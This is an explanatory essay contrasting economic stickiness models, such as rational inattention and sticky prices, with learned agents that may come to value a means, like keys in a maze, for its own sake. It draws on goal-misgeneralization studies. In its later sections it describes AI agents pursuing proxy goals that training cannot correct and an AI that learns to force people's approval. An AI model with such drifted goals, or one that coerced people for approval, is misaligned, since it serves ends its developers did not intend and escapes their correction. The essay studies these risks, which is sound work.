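# Economic Stickiness Models and Learned Agents: What Changes When Utility Is Not Fixed

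## Two reasons an agent may keep doing what no longer pays

In economics, a stickiness model is one in which people or firms adjust late, or only partly, when their circumstances change, because noticing the change, working out a new plan or carrying it out takes time, effort or money, or is possible only occasionally. These models explain the delay without assuming that anyone's goals have changed. For example, a shop that reviews its prices twice a year may respond late to a rise in wholesale costs, even though the shopkeeper still wants profit. An artificial agent that learned its behaviour through training may fail to adjust for a different reason, because it has come to pursue for its own sake something it once pursued because it was useful.

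Suppose an agent in a maze is rewarded for opening chests. Keys bring no reward themselves, but each one opens a chest, so the agent collects them. Then the chests disappear, and the agent keeps collecting keys.

An agent may keep collecting keys after the chests are gone because it is out of date. It may not have noticed the change, or it may have noticed but not yet reworked its plan. Alternatively, it may now want keys for their own sake. Its route through the maze can be the same either way, but the two agents respond differently to correction. An out-of-date agent will stop once it learns that the chests are gone and reworks its plan, whereas an agent that wants keys for their own sake can learn the same thing, calculate just as carefully, and still pick up the next key.

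The contrast is with stickiness models, not economics as a whole, since economists have also built models in which experience changes what people enjoy. Whether AI systems ever come to want what was at first only useful to them is an empirical question that no argument about utility functions can settle.

### Utility, belief and action

Economics has a standard definition of what an agent "wants". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that rational choice theory, which economists developed, often represents goals with a utility function that an agent optimises. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A belief is the probability the agent attaches to an outcome, and an action is anything it can choose to do.

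Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, puts the pieces together in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with the case of a sister who has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. Her sibling believes that she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action, added up:

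EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and going without it scores 0.3, so the sibling gives it. Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but the essay treats them as different types and treats converting one into the other as an error.

Penicillin has instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable only because it leads to something the agent values terminally, or for its own sake. Here the terminal value is the sister's life, and penicillin does not appear in the utility function. Instrumental value, in Yudkowsky's phrase, is "strictly dependent on beliefs-of-fact given a fixed utility function", so a sibling who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would at once stop valuing it. In another example from the same essay, a shopper pockets car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake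 has destroyed the chocolate, and takes the keys out again. The puzzle is why the key collector does not do the same.

As an invented example, suppose an opened chest is worth 1, walking to a key subtracts 0.1 from utility, and the agent assigns probability 0.9 to a key opening a chest. Collecting a key is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, while standing still is worth 0. Once the chests are gone, the correct probability is 0 and collecting a key is worth −0.1, so an agent with unchanged utility and up-to-date beliefs stops. Now suppose the agent's utility also includes a bonus, b, for picking up a key, whether or not the key opens a chest. Without chests, collecting a key is worth b − 0.1, so the agent keeps collecting if b is above 0.1, even though its beliefs and arithmetic are correct. If b is 0.3, collecting a key is worth 1.1 while there are chests and 0.2 when there are none.

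When chests are plentiful, the agent with the bonus and the agent without it both collect keys, so an observer will find them hard to tell apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze in which the training goal is to collect chests and a "proxy" goal rewards keys as well. In most layouts with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the behaviour usually differs, because an agent pursuing the proxy goal makes long detours for keys it doesn't need.

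### What an agent can store

Few agents do such a calculation every time they act. Most rely on a cache, which is a stored action, belief or valuation that they reuse. People do this constantly, and so do learned agents, which are systems whose behaviour comes from training on a signal rather than from a written objective. A chess program that searches for the best score under a rule its programmers wrote is not a learned agent in this sense.

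Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system receives a number called the reward after each step, and training pushes it to collect more reward over time. Its policy is its rule for which action to take in each situation, and its value function is a stored estimate of the reward still to come. Reward and value can differ greatly. In the maze, only opening a chest brings reward, but standing beside a chest with a key in hand has a high value because reward usually follows. A system trained there may well assign a favourable value to keys, even though picking one up never brought any reward.

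*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of research on how animals and people choose, explains that caching replaces the laborious simulation of possible futures with stored predictions. But these predictions reflect what outcomes were worth in the past and change only through direct experience, whereas a planner with a model of its surroundings adjusts as soon as the model changes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* likewise describes cached values as a look-up table that takes little computation to use but is inflexible.

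For the key collector, the three kinds of cache look like this:

| What the agent stores | In the maze | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| An action | "On seeing a key, pick it up" | A reason to reopen the choice and work it out afresh, or enough bad results to wear the response away |
| A belief | "A key will open a chest" | News that the chests are gone, and a new calculation that uses it |
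| A valuation | "A key is worth 0.8" | If the number estimates reward to come: experience of keys that lead nowhere, or a new calculation from an accurate model. If it has become part of what the agent wants: a change in the utility itself |

The word "habit" covers both stored actions and stored valuations, which is partly why they are easy to confuse. In older habit theory, a situation triggers a response that past rewards reinforced. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* sets out another account, in which a habit is a learned link between an action and its long-run value. Either kind can outlast its usefulness. The same article describes experiments in which extensively trained animals persisted after the outcome had changed. The difference would show in the maze if keys became harder to reach. An agent that had stored a value for keys could weigh it against the length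 of the detour, while an agent with only a rule to pick up keys would have no basis for deciding how far to walk for one.

The valuation row of the table has two entries because one stored number can play two roles. Suppose the 0.8 is only an estimate, and after each key the agent moves it a tenth of the way towards the payoff it actually got, now −0.1. The estimate falls below zero after 21 useless keys, and the agent stops. The agent may have known all along that the chests were gone, but that knowledge was stored separately from the number that drove its choices. Persistence despite known facts therefore does not prove that an agent wants what it is collecting. If the agent has the bonus of 0.3, each key is worth 0.2 by the agent's current standard. The same updating lowers its estimate only to 0.2, so it never stops.

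If nothing updates an agent's stored estimate after training ends, an outdated estimate can last as long as a real want, so counting useless keys will not show which one the agent has.

### When a means becomes an end

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the process through which an instrumental goal becomes an intrinsic (terminal) one. Their main example is money. People want it for what it buys, yet many go on wanting more with nothing specific to spend it on. The survey cites experiments in which receiving money activated the reward system of adult brains much as pleasant tastes and smells do. It attributes this to association, since money accompanies satisfaction so regularly that eventually money alone triggers the reward signal. An AI agent trained by reinforcement might similarly come to seek a condition that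 kept coinciding with success. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and they call the discussion of shifting goals the most speculative part of their survey.

The brain's response to a banknote is good evidence of a cached valuation, but it seems to be poor evidence that people value money as an end in itself. A brain that valued money only as a predictor of later pleasures would presumably respond too, since a value function responds to predictors. A person who keeps accumulating money with nothing to buy is a better case, though they may still want it for security or standing.

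Yudkowsky's essay suggests an objection. In the decision system it describes, instrumental value is only a planning shortcut, and a sensible planner discards the cached value wherever the shortcut fails. People don't open car doors all day, for example, because they value it only as a means to something else. An agent built this way could not intrinsify anything. But Yudkowsky also suspects that the human brain does not keep terminal and instrumental values properly apart. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anything inside a given agent separates "a key predicts reward" from "a key is good". The idealised system has that separation by design, but a trained network may not. While chests are plentiful, training that rewards only chests gives little basis for selecting between an agent with the bonus for keys and one without it.

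In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue from several experiments that training an agent on an objective does not ensure that it will pursue that objective. In one experiment, agents trained where chests outnumbered keys went out of their way to gather surplus keys. This is a weaker claim than intrinsification, which would mean that the agent first valued keys as a means and later valued them for themselves. An agent that valued keys for themselves from the start, because keys turn up more often than opened chests and are easier to learn from, would behave the same way without having intrinsified anything.

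A similar ambiguity arises when one agent tries to infer another's goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should have looked for healthier ice cream. The assistant's mistake is about someone else's means and ends, while the key collector's would lie in its own store, but in both cases a single choice doesn't show which things the chooser values for their own sake.

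Direct evidence on AI systems is hard to get. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. They placed a language model in small grid mazes where it needed a key to unlock a door, then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. This resembles the behaviour of the imagined collector, but the model had received its task in a prompt and had no history of training on these keys, so distraction by a goal-like object is enough to explain the result. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) test the question more directly. They instructed agents to pursue a temporary goal as a step towards another one and checked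 whether the agents switched back. They call this a study of "early indicators of intrinsification" and make no claims about the agents' internal states.

### What stickiness models hold fixed

Stickiness models can represent two of the three caches, those of beliefs and actions. In rational inattention, the theory that agents choose how much and what to learn by weighing better decisions against a cost of information, beliefs can lag behind events. In models where agents can revise their plans only occasionally, actions lag. A cached valuation also fits as long as it remains an estimate, because it is then a belief about what keys will bring. The models exclude a change in terminal value. The agent's original utility, which it had when it formed the cache, is also its current utility, which its choices maximise when it later uses the cache.

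The question is which conclusions of these models depend on that exclusion, and which would hold for an agent whose utility had moved.

The invented numbers show two places where the difference between these reasons matters. The first is in measuring the effect of failing to adjust. Under the original utility, each key collected after the chests vanish is a loss of 0.1, and the out-of-date agent would agree once it checked. Under the current utility of the agent with the bonus, the same key is a gain of 0.2. The second is in explaining inattention. A free and accurate report on whether the chests still exist is useful to an agent that wants only chests, since it could save the agent 0.1 on each pointless trip. The report is worth nothing to the agent with the bonus, which will fetch the key either way. An economist who assumed that this agent's utility was fixed and saw it ignore the report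 would conclude that attention takes it a lot of effort.

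## What fixed utility does in inattention and sticky-rule models

An economist has to assume what someone wants before inferring from their behaviour how much effort attention takes them. Rational inattention makes this dependence explicit, because the same utility function determines both what an agent does and how much information it gathers. Christopher Sims introduced the theory in 2003, and *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) reviews the work that followed.

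### Choosing what to find out

Maćkowiak and colleagues use the example of a manager who sets a price. The best price depends on the state of the world, x, which includes demand and costs. The manager does not know x, but she has a prior belief about it, written g(x). She does know her utility function, U(y, x), which gives her profit from charging the price y when the state is x. Her problem has three steps:

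1. She decides what to find out about x, taking into account how she will use the answer.
2. She receives a signal, bears the cost of taking it in, and updates her belief.
3. She picks the price with the highest expected utility under the updated belief.

The cost is mental effort rather than a fee, since the theory concerns people who have plenty of information in front of them and cannot absorb it all. The manager would waste effort if she told apart two signals that lead her to the same price. Each signal therefore goes with exactly one action, and her whole strategy comes down to f(y, x), the probability that the state is x and she does y. She chooses f to maximise

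Σ f(y, x) × U(y, x) − λ × I(y; x)

subject to the condition that, for every x, the values of f(y, x) across all actions add up to g(x).

The sum is her expected utility. I(y; x) is the mutual information between her action and the state, which is how much knowing her action would reduce uncertainty about the state on average, and λ is the utility she gives up for each unit of it. If a manager charges the same price in every state, the mutual information is zero and she gives up nothing. The condition keeps her beliefs consistent, because learning about the state cannot change how likely each state was beforehand.

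With a finite list of actions, the best strategy is partly random. The probability of choosing action i in state x is

P(i | x) = exp[(U(i, x) + α(i)) / λ] / Σⱼ exp[(U(j, x) + α(j)) / λ]

where α(i) = λ log P(i), and P(i) is how often the agent chooses i across all states. Economists call this form a logit. The agent makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The term α(i) is a shift towards actions that looked promising before the agent learned anything, and it has the same effect on choices as some extra utility from action i in every state.

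Suppose the key collector in the maze thinks it equally likely that the chests are still there or gone. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the right choice (fetching a key if there are chests, leaving it if there are none) be worth 1 and the wrong choice 0. Neither action looks better in advance, so the two shifts are equal and cancel out:

P(right) = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

The agent is right 88.1% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 73.1% of the time at λ = 1. As λ rises above 1, accuracy falls towards 50%. These accuracy rates are the best the agent can do once it counts its own effort. At λ = 1, the effort of getting information reduces its expected payoff from 0.731 to 0.620, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

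### A belief that looks like a taste

If the agent starts out 60% confident that the chests are there, with λ still at 1, it fetches the key 87.3% of the time when there are chests and 48.2% of the time when there are none. With even odds, it fetched the key only 26.9% of the time when there were no chests. The difference between the two shifts is now 0.93, and it enters the formula in the same place as a 0.93 bonus for picking up keys. A modest difference in belief therefore looks like a strong liking for keys, even though the agent's utility rewards only the right choice.

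The shift stops resembling the bonus b from the earlier example once the agent's belief changes, because b did not depend on what the agent believed about chests. If the agent's prior returns to 50%, the shift disappears, and at 40% it favours leaving keys alone. An agent that starts out more than 73.1% confident stops looking at its surroundings and always fetches the key. This is about as close to a habit as the basic model gets, and the agent's utility has still not changed.

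When choices repeat over time, the shifts also depend on what the agent has done before, because its past actions reflect what it has learned. Maćkowiak and colleagues show how this delays the agent's response. In a simple case, the agent's new estimate of the state is a weighted average of its latest signal and its old estimate, so its actions adjust gradually when the state changes, and the response peaks later than it would under full information.

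Their review lists ten implications of the theory and sorts them by how much of the theory each one needs:

| Implication | What it means | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The same state can lead to different actions, because the agent makes mistakes | Any noisy information |
| Stakes and cost | Higher stakes or a lower λ make actions respond more to the state | Most models of costly information |
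| Logit with a shift | Choice probabilities follow the formula above | Free choice of what to learn, and a cost based on mutual information |
| Gaussian signals | With bell-shaped uncertainty and quadratic utility, the best signal also has bell-shaped noise | Free choice of what to learn, and a cost based on mutual information |
| Magnified differences | Agents attend more to important variables, which widens the gap between strong and weak responses | A choice of how closely to follow each variable |
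| Volatility | Agents attend more to what varies more, so firms may track their own conditions more closely than the wider economy | A choice of how closely to follow each variable |
| Few actions | A seller who could charge any price may alternate between a regular price and a sale price | Free choice of what to learn |
| Seemingly irrational choices | A new option can redirect attention and make choices inconsistent | A choice of how closely to follow each variable |
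| Posterior invariance | Small changes in the prior often leave the possible final beliefs unchanged | Free choice of what to learn |
| Simplification | An investor may follow one index instead of many separate prices | Free choice of what to learn |

The maze example shows posterior invariance. The agent is 73.1% sure of being right whenever it acts, whether it starts out 50% or 60% confident that there are chests. The row on seemingly irrational choices matters for detecting a change in wants. When a new option reverses a person's choices, their preferences might seem to have changed, even though the option only changed what they look at.

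Maćkowiak and colleagues treat the theory as a benchmark for repeated decisions, in which someone might work out once what is worth looking at, or learn it through experience, and then keep looking at the same things. They do not claim that people solve this problem in their heads. The rule for what to notice is then itself a cache, formed under the utility the person had when they settled on it.

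### Stored prices and stored plans

Agents in rational inattention models usually learn a little all the time, while in other stickiness models they update fully but only occasionally. In Guillermo Calvo's 1983 model, every firm has the same chance of resetting its price in each period, regardless of how long ago it last did so. Mankiw and Reis (2002) compare this model with their own alternative in *Sticky Information versus Sticky Prices*.

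Both models begin with the firm's desired price, the price that would maximise its profit at that moment. In Calvo's model, when a firm can reset its price, it chooses a weighted average of the desired prices it expects now and in the future. Distant dates get less weight because the firm may be able to reset its price again before they arrive. *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves* describes firms in this model as controlling the size of a price change but not its timing.

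In the sticky-information model, every firm sets its price in every period, but only some firms gather new information and recompute their plans, while the rest follow old ones. A firm that last updated nine months ago charges the price it predicted then would be best today. Mankiw and Reis assume that 25% of firms update each quarter. At that rate, about 32% of firms are still using plans made before a shock one year after it hits, and about 10% after two years.

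Firms seek profit in both Calvo's model and the sticky-information model, but the two economies respond differently to the same policy. Mankiw and Reis simulate a central bank that suddenly cuts demand growth from 10% a year to zero. In Calvo's model, inflation falls at once and output does not change. In the sticky-information model, outdated plans keep prices rising, and output falls, reaching its lowest point six quarters later. If the bank credibly announces the policy two years in advance, Calvo's model produces a boom. The sticky-information model still produces a recession, but the total loss of output is about a fifth of what it is without the announcement. Economists can therefore use data to tell whether firms are keeping old prices or following old plans, without assuming that firms have stopped seeking profit.

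In both models, firms update at random times, so utility does not affect the timing. Mankiw and Reis call this an approximation, since how much people think about something depends on what they gain from thinking about it. They cite Christopher Carroll's finding that the public's inflation forecasts catch up with professionals' forecasts faster when there is more news about inflation.

In *Inattentive Producers*, Reis (2006) lets producers choose when to plan. A producer pays a cost each time she gathers information and makes a plan, so she does it only sporadically. In his example, a baker chooses both her next planning date and what to charge until then. Planning less often saves effort, but her prices become more outdated towards the end of each plan.

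A simplified version of the calculation, which ignores interest, shows how she balances the two. Let κ be the cost of one round of planning, and let the expected loss from an old plan grow at a steady rate G, so that after t weeks the baker is losing G × t per week. If she plans every d weeks, her average weekly cost is κ/d for planning and G × d/2 for outdated prices. The total is lowest when

d = √(2κ / G)

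Reis derives the same formula as an approximation for small planning costs. If κ is 1 and G is 0.02, the baker plans every 10 weeks. If planning costs four times as much, she plans every 20 weeks. Even a small cost can produce a long delay, because a price close to the best one loses very little profit. But the costs may not be small. Reis cites Zbaracki and colleagues, who studied a large American manufacturer and estimated that setting its price catalogue cost 1.2% of revenue and 20% of net margin. *Inattentive Consumers* applies the same approach to households that recompute their spending plans only occasionally.

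The models store different things and give utility different amounts of control over updating:

| Model | What the agent stores | What triggers an update | What utility determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | A prior belief and a rule for what to notice | New signals, as precise as the agent has chosen | The action, and the amount and kind of attention |
| Random resets (Calvo) | A price | Chance | The new price |
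| Sticky information (Mankiw and Reis) | A plan for prices, based on old information | Chance | The planned prices |
| Inattentive planning (Reis) | A plan and the date of the next one | The arrival of that date | The planned prices and the date |

The baker's next planning date depends on what she knew when she last planned, so a sudden change in the cost of flour does not bring it forward. Woodford describes another group of models in which firms choose both the timing and the size of each price change. In his own version, firms are also imperfectly informed, and prices are only about 20% more flexible than in a Calvo model with the same average frequency of adjustment. Leaving utility out of the timing therefore makes a fairly modest difference to price flexibility.

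### What one function does

In these models, utility determines which action the agent chooses, how much attention a decision is worth, and how large the loss from an error is. All of the models use utility to choose the action. Even a manager with perfect information would need a utility function to choose a price.

An observer who assumes the wrong utility can misestimate the cost of attention. In the maze example, doubling the value of a right choice from 1 to 2 while λ stays at 1 raises accuracy to 88.1%, just as halving λ did. Behaviour in that problem therefore reveals only the ratio of the stakes to the cost of attention. An economist who sees 73.1% accuracy and assumes that a right choice is worth 1 will calculate that λ is 1. If a right choice is worth 2 to the agent, λ is 2, and the economist has underestimated the cost by half.

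The same ratio determines how far prices lag behind costs. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager whose loss grows with the square of her pricing error. On average, her price moves by a fraction ξ of the full adjustment:

ξ = 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²), or 0 if that is negative

Here r is the size of the stakes, a is how strongly the best price depends on the state, and σ² is the variance of the state under the manager's prior. If r, a and σ² are all 1, then ξ is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 2 or above. A sluggish price could mean that attention is hard for the manager (high λ) or that she cares little about pricing errors (low r). Economists can attribute it to attention only if they have independent reason to trust their value for r.

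Third, a fixed utility lets us measure loss. At λ = 1, the agent in the maze ends up with 0.620 net of its information cost. An agent given the same information without that cost would make the same choices and end up with 0.731. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) finds a similar gap in games. In most games, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether players acquired their information or already had it, yet their welfare can differ enough between the two cases to change which policy is best.

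A fixed U provides the same standard for all three jobs. The baker with an outdated price is losing profit by her own standard, so an economist can add up her losses without having to decide which values to apply. For the agent with a bonus for keys, the economist would have to decide, because the agent's original and current utilities give different measures of the loss.

Most of these models assume fixed utility without comment. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) states the assumption explicitly when it describes the standard model of occasional price changes, in which firms pay a fixed cost to adjust. It lists "constant preferences" alongside perfect perception.

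### Fixed does not mean known

An agent can have a fixed utility function and still be unsure how much utility a choice will give it. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. Hiring gives the employer utility equal to the applicant's quality, x, while rejection gives a known amount, R. The employer does not know x, so the payoff from hiring is uncertain. But the rule that connects quality to utility, U(hire, x) = x, is known and does not change.

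In their numerical example, when the average quality in one group of applicants exceeds R by 0.2, the employer's choices shift by an extra 0.1 or so in favour of hiring. When the difference is 0.35, the shift is about 0.5. Beyond roughly 0.4, the employer hires without looking at the application. In the model, this behaviour comes from beliefs about quality and the effort of checking it, though an outsider might mistake it for a liking for the group itself.

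Uncertainty about one's own tastes works the same way. Suppose someone has never eaten oysters. Let x be whether she likes them. Eating them is worth 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't, and leaving them is worth 0. She can learn about x by asking friends with similar tastes or by trying one. Denti and Ravid note that a model in which people already know their own valuations departs from the rational inattention framework, so the framework allows people to be uncertain about their own tastes.

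The condition in the manager's problem limits how far this idea can go. The values of f(y, x) have to add up to g(x), so the agent's choices can reveal x but cannot change it. If the diner is 50% sure that she likes oysters, her confidence after learning, averaged over everything she might find out, must also be 50%. If eating oysters gives her a taste for them, the probability of x depends on what she does, and the condition fails. Some versions of the theory let past choices affect the state, as spending today affects savings tomorrow, and economists use a related device to model habits and addiction.

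An observer can't always tell whether a single agent has discovered a taste or acquired one. The difference is easier to see in a large group of similar agents. If each agent started with an accurate belief that it had a 50% chance of valuing keys for their own sake, about half should discover that they do. If nearly all of them end up valuing keys this way, either the initial beliefs were wrong or something other than discovery is happening.

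### Why economists hold tastes constant

These models assume that people's utility is fixed without providing evidence for it, and the case for the assumption is mainly that it leads to better explanations. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. An economist who can't explain new behaviour by new tastes must look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices such as the time and skill it takes to enjoy something. Theory restricts how people respond to prices, whereas changes in taste come with "endless degrees of freedom".

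Whatever an agent does on Monday, one can give it a Monday utility function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to everything else, and do the same for Tuesday. This account fits any possible record of behaviour, so it can't predict what the agent will do on Wednesday.

Stigler and Becker apply their approach to habit, using the example of a shopper who may look loyal to one seller but keeps buying there only because searching for a better price takes effort. The longer she goes without searching, the worse her price becomes compared with what she could find. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and her price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase since the last search, she should search again after about √(2C / δp) purchases. With C = 5, p = 10 and δ = 0.01, that is every 10 purchases. This formula has the same form as the one for the baker's planning interval, which Reis derived almost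 thirty years later.

When an economy changes permanently, older people usually adapt less than younger people. Stigler and Becker explain this difference in a similar way: older people have already invested in skills suited to the old conditions and have fewer years to benefit from new ones. The two groups could therefore respond differently even if they had identical preferences, without the old being more attached to tradition.

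Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, because it is a claim about the world rather than a proposition in logic, so they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. But an assumption can be useful for explaining markets and still be false of a particular agent. Some shoppers may return to the same seller to save effort, and others because they have grown fond of the seller. Researchers who always look for the first explanation will miss the shoppers who fit the second.

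The claim that fixed tastes remove the extra freedom also has a problem. Stigler and Becker suggest that people who listen to a lot of music come to listen more because they have built up skill in appreciating it, which makes each hour more rewarding. But nobody observes this skill directly, and an analyst who can assume whatever amount of it fits the data has about as much freedom as one who can assume a new taste. Stigler and Becker would reply that their account makes testable predictions, such as how people with different kinds of addiction respond to a tax. This is a fair reply, but a precise hypothesis about changed tastes could also make testable predictions.

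If the bonus for keys, b, is 0.3, an agent in a maze without chests should fetch a key only when the trip lowers its utility by less than 0.3. An analyst could estimate b from one set of mazes and test the prediction in another, where an agent that walked any distance for a key would refute it. Stigler and Becker's warning applies fully to an analyst who chooses a new b after each observation, but much less to one who sets b in advance and can say what in the agent's training would have produced it.

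## How a learned agent can come to value a means for itself

Stigler and Becker objected to explanations by taste because a taste can change in any direction for no stated reason. A learned agent's training can supply the reason. Temporal-difference learning, a common way of training agents by reward, gives keys a value even though only chests give reward.

### How value moves from the chest to the key

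Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, set out the simplest version of the method in their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*. After every step, the agent corrects V(s), its value estimate for the situation s it was in:

V(s) ← V(s) + η × [reward + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation the agent has just reached, η is the learning rate (between 0 and 1), and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is still partly a guess because it depends on V(s′), which is also an estimate.

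Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Twenty-five minutes later she is stuck in traffic and thinks she has another 25 minutes to go. She can learn from this before she gets home by immediately shifting her original estimate from 30 minutes towards 50.

Suppose that in the maze all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, later reward counts in full (γ = 1) and a chest gives a reward of 1. If the chest opens the moment the agent picks up a key, the key's value rises to 0.5 after one trial, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, because each trial closes half the gap between the key's value and the reward. If the chests stop giving rewards once the key's value has reached 1, that value falls to 0.125 in three trials.

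Usually the agent has to walk from the key to the chest. Standing at the chest then takes over the numbers above, because the reward follows it directly, while the value of holding a key depends on what the agent currently thinks a chest is worth:

| Trial | At the chest, while chests pay | Holding a key, while chests pay | At the chest, once chests are empty | Holding a key, once chests are empty |
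|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With enough trials the key's value approaches 1 too, but it lags behind the chest's. The lag also slows the correction once chests are empty. When the agent opens its first empty chest, the value it puts on keys has not changed. If fetching a key carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent stops fetching keys when their value drops below 0.1, it makes four useless trips when the chest opens at once and seven when the chest is a step away. More steps between means and end would lengthen the delay further.

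So far V(key) is only an estimate, and disappointing trips correct it. But Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes the same kind of update as a change in what an agent wants. He considers a possible future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, using one algorithm to learn facts and another, such as temporal-difference learning, to learn desires. In his example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives a person a new belief, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

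An economist would call V(key) a belief about future reward, and Byrnes would call it a desire. The arithmetic fits both descriptions. The difference starts to matter when reward can no longer correct V(key). Whether reward can still correct it depends on where the agent has stored what it learned and whether it is still learning.

### Where the agent stores the lesson

An agent that learns about keys can store what it learned in its policy, in its value estimates, or in an internal reward or goal that it uses to judge its plans.

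| Where | What the agent stores | What corrects it during training | What happens after training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A strong tendency to walk to keys | Useless trips, which make the action less likely | The tendency stays |
| Value estimate | "Holding a key is worth 1" | Temporal-difference errors | The number stays, but an agent that plans beyond the key can overrule it |
| Internal reward or goal | "Holding a key is good" | Real reward, if the agent still receives it and uses it to revise the goal | The goal stays, and the agent plans to achieve it |

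In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use the agent PlaNet to show how an internal goal can work. PlaNet learns to recognise its current situation and to predict the results of its actions and the reward each result will bring. It then simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted reward for each, and refines its plan towards the best ones.

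Suppose such an agent was trained in a maze where keys always led to chests, and its reward predictor learned to predict reward for keys. Learning to predict the maze better would not fix this and, as Ngo and colleagues point out, could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal. The agent will sooner or later discover a mistake about the maze's layout by walking into a wall, but it will discover a mistake about what counts as reward only if it continues to receive the real reward and learn from it.

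A value estimate can act as a goal. Ngo and colleagues mention planners that judge their plans with a learned value function instead of a reward predictor. Suppose such a planner knows the chests are empty but still has a stored value of 1 for holding a key. If it looks ahead only as far as picking up the key, the plan scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it fetches the key despite knowing that the key is useless. The stored value began as a prediction, though, and planning one step further, to the empty chest, would override it and lower the score to −0.1. Marklund and colleagues construct a case in which even a small error of this kind, mixing a little instrumental value into a reward function, leads to very poor results.

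Some evidence suggests that today's language models contain value estimates. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "value neurons" in these models, along with other neurons that track temporal-difference errors from one step of reasoning to the next. The value neurons help predict the model's confidence before it writes an answer. But a model could use an estimate of its chances of success whatever its goal, so these neurons are not evidence that it values any means for its own sake.

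Some predictions can resist correction even while learning continues. Byrnes discusses a person whose fear of spiders causes the bodily alarm it predicts. Meeting thousands of harmless garden spiders may not help, because each time the prediction triggers the reaction that seems to confirm it. Similarly, suppose picking up a key gives an agent an internal reward exactly equal to the value it already puts on keys, and no other reward follows. The temporal-difference error is then V(key) − V(key) = 0, so the estimate, though still a prediction in form, never changes, and the agent cannot find out that it is wrong.

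Ngo and colleagues assume that training eventually stops, as is common practice, and that any correction it provides stops too. They add that even if training continued, the correction might come too late. They cite an agent that learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it learned to leave some to regrow.

Byrnes argues that continued updating is also dangerous, because it pulls an agent's desires towards whatever the reward function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. An AI that gets reward for human approval might learn to force people to approve. If updating stops early, the desires that remain may depend on accidents such as the order of training.

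### Why reward may not separate the two wants

In the mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, reward may not distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also wants keys. Suppose opening a chest adds 1 to the reward and fetching a key subtracts 0.1. An agent that wants only chests fetches 3 keys and opens 3 chests, for a reward of 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. An agent that also wants keys does the same. Both get the same reward however many of these mazes they train in, so the reward provides no basis for changing only one of them.

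In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that wants only chests still earns 2.7, but the agent that also wants keys fetches all 10 and earns 3 − 1 = 2. If one training maze in a hundred is like this, the agents' earnings differ by an average of 0.007 per maze, or about a quarter of 1% of what they earn. Training could in principle act on a difference that small, but ordinary variation between mazes might hide it for a long time.

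When reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, other features of training must. Ngo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that agents are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and that training methods also tend to favour simple goals. They note that the correlation needn't be perfect, since an agent might learn a goal with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it wasn't rewarded. A handful of mazes with surplus keys could therefore teach an agent to ignore keys in similar mazes, while it still wants them everywhere else.

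Richard Ngo gives a related example in his essay *Value systematization*. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would lead to as much reward as wanting resources. If "acquiring money" is simpler for the AI to represent, the broader value could fade and leave only the narrower one. The AI would end up wanting money, a means, for its own sake, and nobody could tell from its record of rewards that anything had changed.

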